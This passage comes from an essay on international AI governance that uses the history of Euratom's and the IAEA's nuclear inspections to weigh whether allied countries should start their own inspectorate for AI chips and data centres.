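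Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* likewise described a safety channel, not a treaty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries about access, verification and each side's intentions could disrupt any such talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a dialogue that is "not a negotiation at all", in which each side explains how it identifies and handles particular risks. That recommendation is probably realistic, but such a dialogue would not produce a demand for outside inspection like the one Moscow made in 1967.

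On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, in the newsletter amodo. West German nuclear companies, by contrast, lobbied to keep inspectors out. If the developers are sincere, an AI inspectorate would meet less resistance than the IAEA did, although that could change once inspectors asked to see something commercially valuable.

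### Should allies begin on their own?

Speed is the main argument for starting with a bloc. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the countries where the key chip companies are, so a handful of friendly governments could begin counting chips without waiting for China. Euratom's history gives this some support, since it had binding rules for operators in 1959, two years before the IAEA adopted rules even for small reactors. But Euratom's members had already agreed to build a nuclear industry together, and inspections were part of that agreement. An AI alliance would have to persuade each government that the inspectorate was worth having for its own sake. A fast start also would not reassure China any sooner unless the allies let someone else check the results.

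A bloc could also train inspectors. Hardly anyone has verified what a large data centre is doing, and people can gain that experience only in working data centres. Trained inspectors would be difficult to keep. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The bloc could borrow specialists for short periods, as ABACC does, but many of them would come from the companies under inspection.

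The argument that secrets are safer with inspectors from allied countries is more persuasive for governments than for companies. The United States already shares sensitive intelligence with its closest allies, and Belfield thinks similar security rules could protect a joint AI project. Chinese inspectors would raise much greater fears. But West German firms worried about competitors from friendly countries as well as Soviet spies, and a British or Japanese inspector might later work for a competitor of the company he had visited. Checking random racks for tampering, without seeing the programs they run, would remove much of this risk. It would protect secrets almost as well from inspectors sent by rival countries, so it also weakens the case for limiting inspection to allies.

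Critics can object that an AI bloc would certify itself, as Cole said of Euratom. The obvious reply is to have an outside body re-check the bloc's inspections, which worked tolerably well in Europe. But Euratom's 1958 promise to consult the IAEA came to nothing, so an AI bloc would need to give the outside body its rights in the founding agreement, or at least set a date for granting them. Members would have little reason to grant those rights once the system was running without outside checks.

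Exemptions may be a more lasting problem, since the one France obtained in 1957 is still in the Euratom Treaty. Governments already want AI for intelligence and military work, and an American-led bloc would almost certainly exempt some of it. Harack and colleagues expect that future treaties may have to cover even very sensitive uses, and design their methods accordingly. The practical reply is that there would be no agreement without an exemption, and that the bloc could at least limit it. Under the 1973 agreement, a state that withdraws nuclear material for a permitted military use must tell the IAEA how much. A government could likewise declare that it was withdrawing 20,000 chips, without explaining why. This would keep the record of chips accurate, but it would not stop the government from training a forbidden model on the withdrawn chips or copying one onto them from elsewhere.

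The last objection is that a bloc would delay a wider system because its members would defend their privileges, as the five Euratom states did. Delay is a weaker reason to oppose a bloc than exemptions are, because no worldwide AI inspectorate exists for a bloc to displace. It would become a stronger reason if the American and Chinese governments began serious talks on verification, since an allied inspectorate designed without China could complicate those talks.

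### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Researchers disagree about how far the nuclear precedent applies to AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons inspection systems as the strongest models for binding AI rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, records the objection that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima produced a unified response. It also describes an alternative in which several overlapping institutions govern AI instead of one agency.

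The contrast with 1945 can be overstated, since the IAEA's Statute came into force only in 1957, eleven years after the United States proposed an international atomic authority. Belfield also expects tests of new models to produce evidence that could help governments agree about the danger. That agreement would not be enough, though, since the Euratom states and the Soviet Union both accepted that nuclear weapons were dangerous and still argued for years about who should inspect.

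The archival histories of Euratom give a different reason for caution. Krige links Washington's 1958 decision to its support for European integration, and no comparable project now gives the United States a reason to favour an allied AI inspectorate. The compromise also looks partly accidental in Bunn's account of the NPT talks, so it is weak evidence that similar circumstances would produce another.

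A further limit is that the IAEA has to leave action against a violator to others, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains. The United States and China can each veto such action in the Security Council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand special inspections of a country backed by a great power. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Even then, a great power could refuse to let inspectors in.

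### Two readings of the twenty years

The agreement with the IAEA took effect in February 1977, almost twenty years after the Euratom Treaty was signed in March 1957. On an optimistic reading, this shows that rival inspection systems can reach an agreement, so a bloc that starts its own AI inspections today could later cooperate with others.

The other reading is that such a process is too slow for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Even counted only from the superpowers' draft treaty of August 1967, the process took nine and a half years, or about 5 to 19 such cycles. A method for checking data centres could therefore be obsolete before the agreement on it came into force. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the same general point about diplomacy and AI, though it also describes a 2025 proposal for the United States and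 China to set up an international agency by 2028.

The total overstates how long the bargaining must take. For much of the first decade, the IAEA had only partial safeguards and no treaty required Euratom to accept them. The two organisations negotiated their agreement in about eight months, then took more than four years to bring it into force. Governments could shorten that last stage. Argentina and Brazil began provisional inspections before they had signed a treaty, and an AI bloc could likewise let an outside body do trial re-checks before signing an agreement.

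The years before the talks would be harder to cut, because the parties spent them deciding whether they wanted an agreement at all. Both superpowers came to want the NPT, and by late 1967 the inspection article was the main obstacle to it. The United States and China had not reached that point by late 2026. The hopeful reading is right that two inspectorates can fit together once their governments want them to, but it gives no reason to expect that governments will want this in time. If the allies do start alone, the Euratom dates favour including the outside check from the beginning, when it would take months to negotiate, over adding it after the members have grown used to doing without it.
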